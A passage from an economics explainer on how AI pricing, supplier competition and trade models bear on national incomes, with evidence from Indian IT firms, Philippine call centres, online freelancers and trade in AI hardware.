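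The same reasoning gives a ceiling on the supplier's share for more recent models. Whatever the supplier's own cost, its share can't exceed the price of the AI divided by the domestic cost of the work. The software repair from the earlier example costs $24 with Opus 5.5. If a developer paid $60 an hour would need four hours for it, the domestic cost is $240 and the supplier's share is at most 0.1. If someone then has to spend an hour checking the AI's work, the AI replaces only three hours and the ceiling rises to 0.13.

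List prices for usage are generally the same worldwide, however, so buyers in poorer countries save less. Where a developer costs $10 an hour, the same repair replaces $30 of work after checking, and the $24 price gives a ceiling of 0.8. This doesn't prove that the supplier keeps 80% of the saving, because some of the $24 pays for computers. But the buyer still saves only $6, compared with $156 in the rich country.

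Prices of newer models follow a less regular pattern, and suppliers do try high ones. In February 2025 OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, several times what it charged for its other general models. It withdrew the model from developers that July and launched GPT-5 in August at $1.25 and $10.

Anthropic kept its Opus models at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens from March 2024 until November 2025, when it cut the prices to $5 and $25. Opus 5.5 is slightly cheaper. The software repair would have cost $90 at the 2024 prices, and the 2024 model would probably have failed at it.

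Competition is the most likely reason for the price cuts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models close to the frontier, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. That June, OpenAI cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80%. Google was also competing hard at the time, so DeepSeek was not the only pressure on OpenAI's prices.

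Open-weight models hold down prices only for work they can do, so it matters how far they trail the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind the best models on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind the frontier.

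A supplier whose model has a new ability can charge a high price for it until open-weight models catch up. This is a much milder problem for an importing country than a permanent monopoly, although companies that always need the newest model will keep paying the premium.

### Cheap plans and the cost of leaving

Low prices for consumers in poorer countries don't necessarily show that AI companies face strong competition. OpenAI's plan for about $5 a month in India is what a company with market power would offer, because Indian customers won't pay American prices. If competition had pushed prices down to cost everywhere, companies would have little room for such a discount.

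The offers that followed look more like competition for customers. OpenAI gave Indian users who signed up from November 2025 a free year, and Google gave customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 free months of its paid plan. Indian users get a good deal while the offers last, and the companies presumably expect some of them to stay and pay later.

Tucker says economists should watch for switching costs, and that predictions about how hard it would be to enter the AI market have proved completely wrong. For a business that sends text to a model and gets text back, changing supplier can take little more than new settings and some testing. Switching is harder for a business whose agents work inside one supplier's tools, or that buys AI under the same cloud contract as its data storage.

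Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical managers on switching suppliers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%. In a market growing this fast, new customers and projects can shift market shares even if existing customers rarely leave. The protection this gives buyers will weaken as growth slows.

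Suppliers may then be able to raise prices. Tucker said in the interview that companies, afraid of seeming behind on AI, were running experiments that made no short-term commercial sense, so today's prices may be lower than those they will eventually want. The markups Lehr and Restrepo describe rise as workers leave an occupation, and Levy Yeyati adds that losing domestic skills makes the human alternative more expensive. In his model, though, that loss doesn't affect the price as long as a rival's offer sets the ceiling. The monopoly Athey and Scott Morton describe fits the 2026 market poorly, but it shows what importing countries would face if the rivals merged, failed or stopped publishing their models.

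### What a local rival was worth in India

India's antibiotics market gives some idea of what such a loss could cost. Until 2005 India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves, so Indian companies legally sold their own versions of drugs that foreign companies had patented elsewhere. World Trade Organization rules required India to change its law. In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (2006), Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia asked what India would have lost if patents had removed the Indian versions of fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin.

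They used monthly regional prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how buyers switched between products when prices changed. They inferred the producers' costs from those responses and the observed prices, then simulated a market without the four groups of Indian products.

India would have lost about $305 million a year, roughly half of its 2000 sales of the wider class of antibiotics. Indian producers' lost profits would have made up only about $50 million of this, and consumers would have borne the rest. Foreign companies would have gained far less than India lost.

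Losing the Indian products also hurt buyers when the simulation used regulation to hold prices down. Buyers preferred these products to foreign ones with the same active ingredient, probably because Indian companies distributed them more widely. Something similar could happen with AI. Athey and Scott Morton note that global suppliers may not all invest in adapting and distributing their products in small countries, and a local company that builds on an open-weight model might serve a language or an industry that larger suppliers neglect.

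The study simulated a change that hadn't happened yet, and the actual effects were milder. *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal, 2016) found that patents raised drug prices in India by only 3% to 6% on average and hardly changed the number of companies selling in the market. Prices rose more for newer drugs and for those that a single company was already making when the patent system began. The two studies are consistent because the large losses in the simulation came from rivals leaving the market, and in practice most of them stayed.

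## Do cheaper imports make up for falling export prices?

Competition between suppliers keeps AI equally cheap for an importing country and for the foreign firms that compete with its exporters. When those firms cut their prices, the country pays less for imports but also earns less from exports. In the earlier worked example, where a third of exports were office services, the country lost more than twice as much on exports as it saved on non-AI imports.

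A country that sells copper or beach holidays gets cheaper imports without losing much export revenue, because AI does little to help its rivals undercut it. If foreigners spend some of their gains from AI on holidays, the prices a tourist destination charges may even rise.

For countries that do compete with AI users, the damage depends on how readily customers switch. Take a bookkeeping firm that doesn't use AI and whose foreign rivals all cut their prices by 10%. Customers worldwide spend a fixed total on bookkeeping, and the firm is a small part of the market. If it keeps its price where it was, its revenue is multiplied by

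$$0.9^{\,\sigma-1}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the ease of switching. With $\sigma$ at 2 the firm loses 10% of its revenue, and with $\sigma$ at 5 it loses 34%. If the firm matches the price cut instead, it keeps its revenue but has to do 11% more work to earn it, which is much easier if it adopts AI too.

### Samuelson's example

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004) that a trading partner's progress can make a country permanently poorer if that progress is in making the goods the country exports. He was thinking of China and the United States.

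His argument needs only two countries and two products, here services and goods. The home country has 100 workers, each of whom can produce 2 units of services or half a unit of goods. Its partner has 1,000 workers, each of whom can produce 0.2 units of goods or some smaller amount of services. Households in both countries split their spending equally between the two products. The table shows what happens as the partner gets better at services and nothing else changes.

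| Services per worker in the partner country | Price of services (in goods) | What the home country exports | Home country's real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | Services | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 | Services | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Services | 71 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Nothing | 50 |
| 1.6 | 0.125 | Goods | 71 |
| 3.2 | 0.0625 | Goods | 100 |

The partner's early progress in services does not hurt the home country, because the partner is still better off making goods and buying services. After that, the partner's workers start to compete and the price of services falls. When they produce 0.8 units of services each, both countries give up four units of services for each unit of goods, so neither gains from trade, and the home country's income has halved. If the partner keeps improving, the home country switches to exporting goods and its income recovers. If the partner had instead become four times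 as productive in goods, the home country's real income would have doubled.

The loss has a limit. A country can always stop trading and make everything itself, so a partner's progress can't cost it more than its whole gain from trade. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012) that in several standard models this gain is

$$1-\lambda^{1/\varepsilon}$$

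where $\lambda$ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own products and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly trade responds to trade costs. If a country spends 30% of its income on imports and $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is about 7% of income. Models that include supply chains give larger figures.

Samuelson didn't recommend tariffs, which would reduce trade even further. Jagdish Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T. N. Srinivasan accepted his logic in *The Muddles over Outsourcing* (2004) but doubted that it described the usual case. As Europe and Japan caught up with the United States after the Second World War, trade among the three grew, because rich countries buy different varieties of the same products from one another. Samuelson's example has only two standard products, so it leaves out this kind of trade.

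Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested Samuelson's conjecture with a model of many countries in *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (2014). They compared even growth across Chinese industries with growth concentrated in China's weakest industries. Contrary to the conjecture, most countries gained much more when the weak industries caught up. Many countries already sold the products China was good at, such as clothing, so the world gained little from having more of them.

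The same reasoning is less reassuring for exporters of services that AI can help produce. AI raises productivity in the same few industries in many countries at once, so competition increases most in those markets. Buyers of these services benefit greatly, but how sellers fare depends on whether they keep up with their competitors.

### Task gains, exposure and adoption

Filippucci and colleagues, at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, have estimated how these effects add up for OECD and G20 countries over ten years. They begin by calculating how much AI raises productivity in each industry of each country:

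$$\text{productivity gain}=\text{task gain}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{rise in adoption}$$

The task gain is how much more productive people become when they use AI for a suitable task. Experiments have found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and the economists use 30% for every country.

Exposure is the share of an industry's tasks that AI can speed up substantially. It is estimated from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, alone or with extra software built around them. With the extra software, economy-wide exposure ranges from just over 30% to 60%. The ratings predate agents that can repair software on their own, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

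Adoption is the share of firms that use AI intensively in their core business. In 2024 it averaged about 4% across the OECD, ranging from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland. The economists assume that it will follow an S-shaped curve, as earlier technologies did. In the central scenario, AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet, which about 40% of American firms had adopted after ten years. The slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, and the fast one on that of mobile phones.

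Even by the more cautious measure, 52% of tasks in IT services are exposed to AI, so a 40-percentage-point rise in adoption would raise productivity there by 30% × 52% × 40%, or about 6% over the decade. Projected gains are about 1% in farming and other manual industries and can exceed 10% in finance, telecommunications and professional services.

Adoption causes most of the differences in gains between countries. If every country adopted AI as much as the United States, even those that benefit least would gain about 0.7 percentage points a year in labour productivity, rather than 0.1. Adoption is also the least reliable input. The method used to fill gaps in the statistics puts India's current adoption at 0.04%, but business surveys suggest it is 9.3%, about 50% higher than America's. Most of the published discussion uses the high figure, which gives India gains similar to those of rich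 countries.

### From cheaper production to national income

The productivity gains go into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 industries, based on trade and production data for 2019. In the model, an industry that becomes more productive charges less, so customers at home and abroad buy more from it and less from its rivals. Wages and profits adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Workers can change industries but not countries, and capital stays in its industry. Buyers switch between countries more readily for standard products such as oil than for specialised services.

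The change in a country's real income per head then has three parts:

$$d\log W_m=\underbrace{\sum_i \lambda^m_{im}\,d\log A_{im}}_{\text{domestic}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\neq m}\sum_i \lambda^m_{ic}\,d\log A_{ic}}_{\text{foreign}}+\text{allocation}$$

$W_m$ is real income per head in country $m$, and $A_{ic}$ is the productivity of industry $i$ in country $c$. The weight $\lambda^m_{ic}$ measures how much consumption in country $m$ depends on that industry, directly or through supply chains. If Chinese steelmakers become more productive and Turkish carmakers use their steel, German buyers of Turkish cars benefit, and this gain is part of Germany's foreign contribution in the model.

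The allocation effect is the change in the earnings of a country's workers and capital, minus the change in the earnings of the workers and capital, at home and abroad, that produce what the country buys. It resembles the terms of trade, but compares earnings rather than product prices. When a country's exporters lose customers to cheaper rivals, residents' earnings fall relative to those of the people they buy from, and the effect is negative.

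In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per head in OECD countries. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points in the slow scenario and 0.2 to 1.2 in the fast one. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom.

Some figures in the paper are annual and others are ten-year totals. In the text, the foreign contribution is 3 to 4 percentage points for Luxembourg and Ireland, and 1 to 1.5 points for countries such as Latvia, Greece, Mexico and Colombia. These must be ten-year totals, because no country gains more than 0.95 points a year from all sources in the central scenario. That works out to 0.3 to 0.4 points a year for the first group and 0.1 to 0.15 points for the second.

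Cheaper imports make up a larger share of the total gains in countries that adopt little AI themselves than in other countries. They account for up to half of the gains in Central and Eastern Europe and more than half in Latin America. But Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica also have large negative allocation effects, because their firms lose business to competitors that use more AI.

### What happens to a country that stays out

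In a separate set of simulations, one country at a time doesn't adopt AI while all the others do. That country still gets the same foreign contribution from cheaper imports, but its firms compete with rivals whose costs have fallen.

The median OECD country then gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.3% over ten years. For someone earning €40,000, that would be worth €120 a year after ten years. In this case, cheaper imports slightly more than make up for the lost export earnings.

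Countries that rely more on exports from the five industries most exposed to AI have more to lose. These industries supply about 40% of the exports of the United Kingdom and Israel. Staying out loses each country about 0.2 points a year through reduced competitiveness, about a quarter of its total gain in the central scenario. Luxembourg, where these industries supply three quarters of exports, gains only 0.03 points, despite having one of the largest savings on imports. Ireland gains 0.14 points.

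Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose heavily, even though AI does little for mining, because buyers of oil and ore switch suppliers over small differences in price. This result is less convincing because reserves and production quotas, as well as costs, limit how much oil a rival can sell.

The experiment is exaggerated, since no country is likely to avoid AI altogether. But it comes fairly close to the forecast for Mexico and Colombia, where only 2% to 10% of firms are projected to use AI intensively by 2034, compared with 30% to 60% in the leading countries.

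Countries could also learn to use AI from their trading partners. When Filippucci and colleagues assume that this happens about as fast as ideas spread through patents, their results change little. When they make learning six times as strong, Mexico's gains triple and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40% to 90%. They chose that strength so that Latin American adoption would rise as fast as in the slowest EU countries, so these larger gains mostly show how much Latin American countries would benefit from catching up.

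### The missing bill

The OECD-Harvard model explicitly leaves out the production, supply and cost of AI. In the model, firms become more productive when they adopt AI, and nobody pays a foreign supplier. The stated defense is that this is reasonable over ten years if competition passes the savings on to users as low prices. AI prices have fallen over the past few years, which supports that assumption so far.

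If a country's bill for foreign AI grew to 1% of GDP over the decade, this omitted cost would take about 0.1 percentage points a year off real income growth. That is about a tenth of the benefit for a country gaining 0.95 points, but all of it for a country gaining 0.1 points. But countries with small gains would use less AI, so their bill should be smaller.

High AI prices would also reduce the foreign contribution, because the British insurer that sells to Greece has to pay for AI too and would pass on less of its saving. If suppliers took half of every user's saving, the gains outside the supplying countries would roughly halve, and the United States would collect much of the difference. The model therefore probably understates America's gains and overstates its customers' gains.

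The model also leaves out two ways AI could affect service exporters. AI may help them by translating languages and explaining foreign regulations, which would make trade cheaper. But it may also hurt them by leading multinational companies to bring customer service back home.

### The WTO's model, where countries import AI

The World Trade Organization's model in *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) assumes that firms shift some tasks from workers to AI services, and that AI also lowers the cost of trading. Producing AI services takes capital and labour, and countries can trade them, so a country without its own AI industry can import them.

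The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects how much AI will add to real GDP by 2040 under four assumptions about how far poorer countries catch up.

| Scenario | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income | AI importers | AI exporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| Poorer countries improve their digital infrastructure | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
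| They also match the leaders' productivity in tasks that AI automates | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| They catch up in producing AI instead | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 13.0% |

Using AI well narrows the gap between importers and exporters from 3.1 points to 0.6. Learning to produce AI adds almost nothing beyond the gains from better infrastructure. The WTO explains that countries can easily import AI and that the AI industry is still small compared with the industries that use it.

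Over the fifteen years these figures cover, the gains without catch-up are about 0.5 percentage points a year for low-income countries and 0.9 for high-income countries. Low-income countries thus do much better than Mexico or Colombia do in the OECD-Harvard model. One reason is that the WTO includes lower trade costs, which produce about half of its projected growth in trade. Another is that the OECD-Harvard model projects only small gains over the next ten years for a country whose firms use little AI today.

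Results like these depend heavily on what modellers include. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI will raise world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. A year earlier, the WTO had projected 14%, even though it assumed productivity gains that were in some respects larger and more even. The newer model includes more ways for AI to reduce trade costs, an AI services industry that grows quickly and trades heavily, and higher productivity growth.

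The WTO's summary describes its headline numbers as increases in income, but they measure real GDP, so they don't show whether importers' terms of trade would improve.

The WTO also expects the return on capital to rise by about 14% relative to wages, because AI services replace labour and producing them takes a lot of capital. In the scenario without catch-up, the rise is 16% in AI-exporting countries and 12% in AI-importing ones. If foreigners own the data centres in an importing country, part of its extra GDP will go abroad as profit.

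### Models with worse outcomes for poor countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, is more pessimistic about the gap between countries. Their model accounts for how exposed a country's industries are to AI, how prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the technology and data it needs. They find that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would narrow the gap without closing it. The model treats access as a condition for using AI, rather than as a purchase with a price that could rise or fall.

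They also find that exchange rates may help poorer countries less than usual. When productivity in a country's export industries grows quickly, wages rise across its economy, local services such as haircuts and restaurant meals become more expensive, and its currency tends to strengthen in real terms, which helps exporters in other countries compete. AI raises productivity largely in services that firms sell at home, so the prices of those services fall and the currency is less likely to strengthen.

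The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could worsen developing countries' terms of trade. They argued that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are what most developing countries sell. Demand for those exports could fall far enough to leave some countries poorer, while a few dominant firms in rich countries kept the profits. Korinek and Stiglitz didn't estimate how likely this is.

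*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022), by Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and colleagues, models a rich and a poor country that differ only in overall productivity. AI is a kind of capital, called robots, that can replace workers. Because wages are higher in the rich country, it uses more robots and gains more when they improve. Investment also moves there from the poor country, whose GDP falls for a time. In an extension where robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's terms of trade may worsen permanently.

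This is much closer to Samuelson's result than to the OECD-Harvard model's, mainly because investment can leave the poor country and robots compete directly with the workers its exports depend on. Filippucci and colleagues don't model capital moving between countries, and they assume AI raises productivity in the same way whether it replaces workers or helps them. They also project modest productivity gains of 1% to 10% over ten years. A technology that replaced most unskilled work would push export prices down far more.

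Fragmentation of the world economy could add to the cost of AI. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, treat chips, data centres and model weights as a traded input that becomes more expensive at home when the currency weakens in real terms. A country's currency often weakens when its export prices fall, so the same fall could make AI more expensive. They find that geopolitical barriers to investment do the most damage in countries that are already behind in AI.

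| Model | What AI is | Do importers pay foreigners for AI? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | A rise in productivity | No | Real income grows 0.1 to 0.95 points a year faster in OECD countries |
| Bekkers and colleagues | A traded service that replaces labour | Yes | Real GDP grows about 0.5 to 0.9 points a year faster without catch-up |
| Cerutti and colleagues | A rise in productivity that depends on access | No | Advanced economies gain more than twice as much as low-income ones |
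| Alonso and colleagues | Capital that replaces labour | Only as a return to foreign investors | Poor countries' terms of trade may worsen permanently |
| Toledo and Montes-Rojas | A traded capital input | Yes | Barriers to investment hurt countries behind in AI most |

None of these models combines falling export prices with an AI supplier that can raise its own price. Athey and Scott Morton model such a supplier but leave exports out of their main analysis. A country that sells office services and buys AI from a dominant firm could face both problems. Its customers would pay less for its work because AI does the same job cheaply, and the supplier could raise the price of the AI the country needs to compete.

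## How are service exporters and hardware exporters faring?

Clients of India's IT companies are asking to pay 25% to 30% less for the same work, while South Korea's goods sell for 44% more on average than they did a year ago. AI is a large part of the reason in both cases, because it can do some of the work that Indian companies sell and can't run without the memory chips that South Korean companies make.

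### How much the service exporters have at stake

India's technology services industry earns about $265bn a year, nearly 7% of GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026) by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Roughly four fifths of that comes from abroad, so exports are worth about 5.5% of GDP.

In the Philippines, call centres, back offices and IT companies bring in about $40bn a year. Hiru News reports that this is more than 8% of GDP and that around 70% of the work comes from North America. Philippine exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2bn in 2005 to $29.4bn in 2023, according to World Bank figures in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025).

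Ireland's exports look far larger relative to its economy. It sold $173bn of information and communication services in 2024, more than a quarter of its GDP. By the earlier rule for trade prices, a 10% fall in the price of these services would cost India about 0.55% of GDP, the Philippines about 0.8% and Ireland, on paper, almost 3%.

But most of the Irish loss would fall on American shareholders. In the earlier example, an Irish subsidiary sold AI for €100, paid €70 to its American parent and kept €20 as profit. Suppose the customer now pays €80. If the parent cuts its charge to €50, Ireland's export and import prices both fall by €20 and Irish incomes don't change. If the parent keeps charging €70, the subsidiary's profit disappears and Irish GDP falls by €20, but Ireland loses only the tax on that profit, about €3 at a 15% rate.

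AI could raise or lower Irish exports. Investors worry that it will make some established software obsolete, but AI companies bill many of their subscriptions through Ireland.

### Indian IT companies do more work for the same money

Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized Indian company Persistent Systems, gave the figure of 25% to 30% in Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). He said clients also expect faster delivery. Jimit Arora of the research firm Everest Group called it "a desperate market for the service providers".

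Many IT clients now reopen contracts within 24 months of signing instead of waiting until renewal to renegotiate prices, according to HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026). Nearshore Americas' *Global Clients Demand that Indian Firms Slash Fees* puts the share of current contracts under renegotiation at 20% to 30%. Clients want new clauses that require Indian companies to pass on their savings from AI.

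The investment bank Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce the Indian IT industry's revenue by 3% to 4% in the financial year to March 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Clients now save 25% to 40% when they renew contracts, up from the usual 15% to 25% before AI, so AI has added roughly 10 to 15 percentage points to the discount. If 20% to 30% of contracts are discounted by an extra 10 to 15 points, revenue falls by 2% to 4.5%, which fits Nomura's estimate.

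A 3.5% price fall on exports worth 5.5% of GDP costs India about 0.2% of GDP a year. If clients eventually repriced every contract, the total loss would be about 0.7% of GDP.

Indian companies are using AI too, so the same work no longer takes them as much effort. In April to June 2026 the four largest companies (TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech) grew by only 1% to 3%. If their prices fell 3% to 4%, they must have done about 4% to 7% more work. Yet several large employers have cut staff by as much as 6% this year, according to Semafor's *India's IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026).

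Indian IT companies have maintained their profit margins. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS kept its operating margin at 24% in July to September and Infosys at 21%. A weaker rupee helped, because these companies earn dollars and pay most of their staff in rupees. The price cuts have therefore hurt workers more than they have hurt profits, though share prices in the sector have fallen by about a fifth. Whether India as a whole is poorer depends on how much the people IT companies no longer employ can earn elsewhere.

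Contract terms determine how much of the savings from AI stays in India. TCS now ties about 80% of its contracts in finance, human resources and similar services to results rather than hours. Cognizant and Daimler Truck have agreed to share the savings from AI. HCLTech agreed to work unpaid for the German utility E.ON for a year, and after that to earn money only from efficiency gains. If AI cuts the cost of a job from 100 to 60, splitting the saving equally lowers India's export price by 20, while passing on the full saving lowers it by 40.

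### The Philippines: slower hiring, little change in revenue per worker

The Philippine industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, when its call centres and business-process companies added roughly 60,000 workers, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But revenue is growing faster than employment. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) gives a forecast of 5.3% growth in revenue and 3.6% in jobs for 2026, compared with 9.2% and 8.2% in 2023.

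*PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the industry association, IBPAP, has also cut its targets for 2028. IBPAP's president calls the new strategy a shift "from capacity to capability", meaning more value from each worker rather than more workers. The targets look less impressive when divided by the number of jobs.

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
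|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40bn | 1.90m | $21,100 |
| 2028 target, set in 2022 | $59bn | 2.50m | $23,600 |
| 2028 outlook, low case | $43.3bn | 1.85m | $23,400 |
| 2028 outlook, high case | $50.5bn | 2.14m | $23,600 |

IBPAP's new outlook has less revenue and fewer workers than the old target, but almost the same revenue per worker.

The 2026 forecast implies that revenue per worker will grow about 1.6%, probably less than American inflation. If AI is also helping each worker do more, then after inflation the price of a unit of work is falling faster than revenue per worker. In a 2025 study, AI assistance let customer-support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. Nobody publishes the actual price per resolved problem, but it would have fallen by about 12% if every Filipino agent had made that gain while revenue per worker rose 1.6%.

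The job figures may also overstate how many people are working. Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without dismissing them. Workers allege that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre staff after Verizon ended a contract. Lost contracts may have causes other than AI, since the US Congress is considering a bill to keep call centres in America.

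### Studies that isolate AI's effect

Indian and Philippine companies face high energy prices, conflict in the Middle East and cautious clients, so their accounts don't isolate the effect of AI. Researchers can estimate that effect better with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares work that AI can do with work it can't, before and after an AI tool comes out. If the two kinds of work had followed similar trends until then, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to AI.

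*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* studies Indian IT companies. Net hiring at the companies most exposed to AI slowed from 8.3% of staff a year to 3.1%, while it stayed near 7.7% at engineering and research companies, which are less exposed. The estimated effect is a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the sample with the best data, the only one where the effect is statistically significant. Companies that hired heavily during the pandemic might also have slowed their hiring anyway.

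In South Asia, job listings for occupations that are highly exposed to AI and need little human judgement fell by about 20% after ChatGPT's release. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites this figure from an October 2025 World Bank report. The bank's April 2026 update found slower hiring at multinationals' local offices and at companies that supply global value chains.

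The most detailed evidence comes from online freelance platforms. Clients in rich countries use them to hire people in countries such as India and Bangladesh, and most jobs are short, so demand changes quickly when a new tool appears. Much of the research is early evidence because it covers only the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, and today's AI agents can do far more.

*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Freelancers faced more competition for the remaining jobs.

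*Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% lower than expected, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%, and demand for people who build chatbots nearly tripled. Beginners lost work even in fields where AI helps.

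Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost about 2% of their jobs and 5% of their monthly earnings. Earnings fell more than jobs, so clients were probably paying less per job or ordering smaller ones. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarises the study, a strong record didn't protect freelancers.

According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), Upwork clients offer about the same hourly rate for AI-related work as for other work of the same type, but they buy about 41% more hours of it in the first 90 days. The paper compares different kinds of job at the same time, so it doesn't show that AI caused the extra hours. It does suggest that freelancers who move into AI work get more hours rather than a higher rate.

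*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools know how quickly a freelancer can finish the job and base the price on that. Thirty interviews can't measure a price change, but they help explain why gains in speed might go to the client. Competing commodity producers pass their productivity gains on to buyers for the same reason.

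Cao and Li found that ChatGPT helped non-native English speakers win more work on Upwork, according to NUS's *Levelling the playing field*. This helps a Bangladeshi freelancer compete with a Canadian, but it could hurt the Philippines and India, whose good English has been one of the main things clients pay for.

### Does cheaper work bring more of it?

Optimists expect lower prices to bring in new customers, but a company that cuts its prices by 30% must sell 43% more work to earn the same revenue.

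Persistent, a mid-sized Indian company, says AI is helping it win larger deals than before, and its revenue grew 16% in April to June. Coforge, another mid-sized Indian company, grew by a third. Some of this growth came from work won from larger Indian rivals, which no longer gain as much from having hundreds of thousands of staff. That work doesn't add to India's exports.

The other hope is that exporters will move into more valuable work. Nomura thinks the threat of obsolescence is overstated because large companies will still need someone to connect AI to their own systems. It expects AI-related business to grow from about 10% of Indian IT revenue to 15–20% by March 2028.

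AI already accounts for 10% of TCS's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026), but the company's total revenue has barely grown. For AI to reach 15% of revenue without the older business shrinking, total revenue would have to grow by 6%, and for AI to reach 20%, by 12.5%. If total revenue grows only 3%, the older business shrinks by about 3% in the first case and 8% in the second. Some of the AI revenue is probably older work relabeled as AI.

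Pessimists expect clients to do the work themselves with AI. Indian executives told Reuters that they have already lost some contracts this way. Gupta (2026) describes a clear case at Opendoor, an American property company that opened a development centre in India in 2024 to handle manual work. In June 2026 it laid off all 250 employees there, and its chief executive wrote that the company's operational work belonged in America, where its customers are.

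When a company takes outsourced work in-house, the work can stay in the same country. Many multinationals run their own offices in India and the Philippines, and the work those offices do for the parent company still counts as an export. These offices have created more than 20,000 jobs in the Philippines. An exporting country loses the income only when the work goes to staff or computers elsewhere.

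So far, India's extra work has roughly offset its lower prices, so revenue has grown slowly and employment has fallen. This is better than what happened to Opendoor's staff but worse than optimists expected.

Forecasters disagree about how long the pressure from price cuts will last. Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already gone through one round of cuts. Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reports that the brokerage Systematix expects more pressure on prices in the near to medium term, even as demand for AI projects grows. Nomura's reasoning depends on there being only one round, but clients who got lower prices because AI made the work faster have good reason to ask again when AI improves.

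### What AI builders buy

Data centres need chips, memory, servers, transformers, cooling systems and a lot of copper. Most of these goods are traded internationally. Allianz Trade estimates that world exports of "AI-enabling" goods were $3.8tn in 2025, or 15% of global trade, and that Asia sold 65% of them. The category includes many goods that end up in phones and cars.

*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) takes a narrower measure, using a language model to identify which of the thousands of detailed product codes in US trade data cover goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US goods imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Imports of them grew 73% over those two years, while all other goods imports grew 3%. Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in these products.

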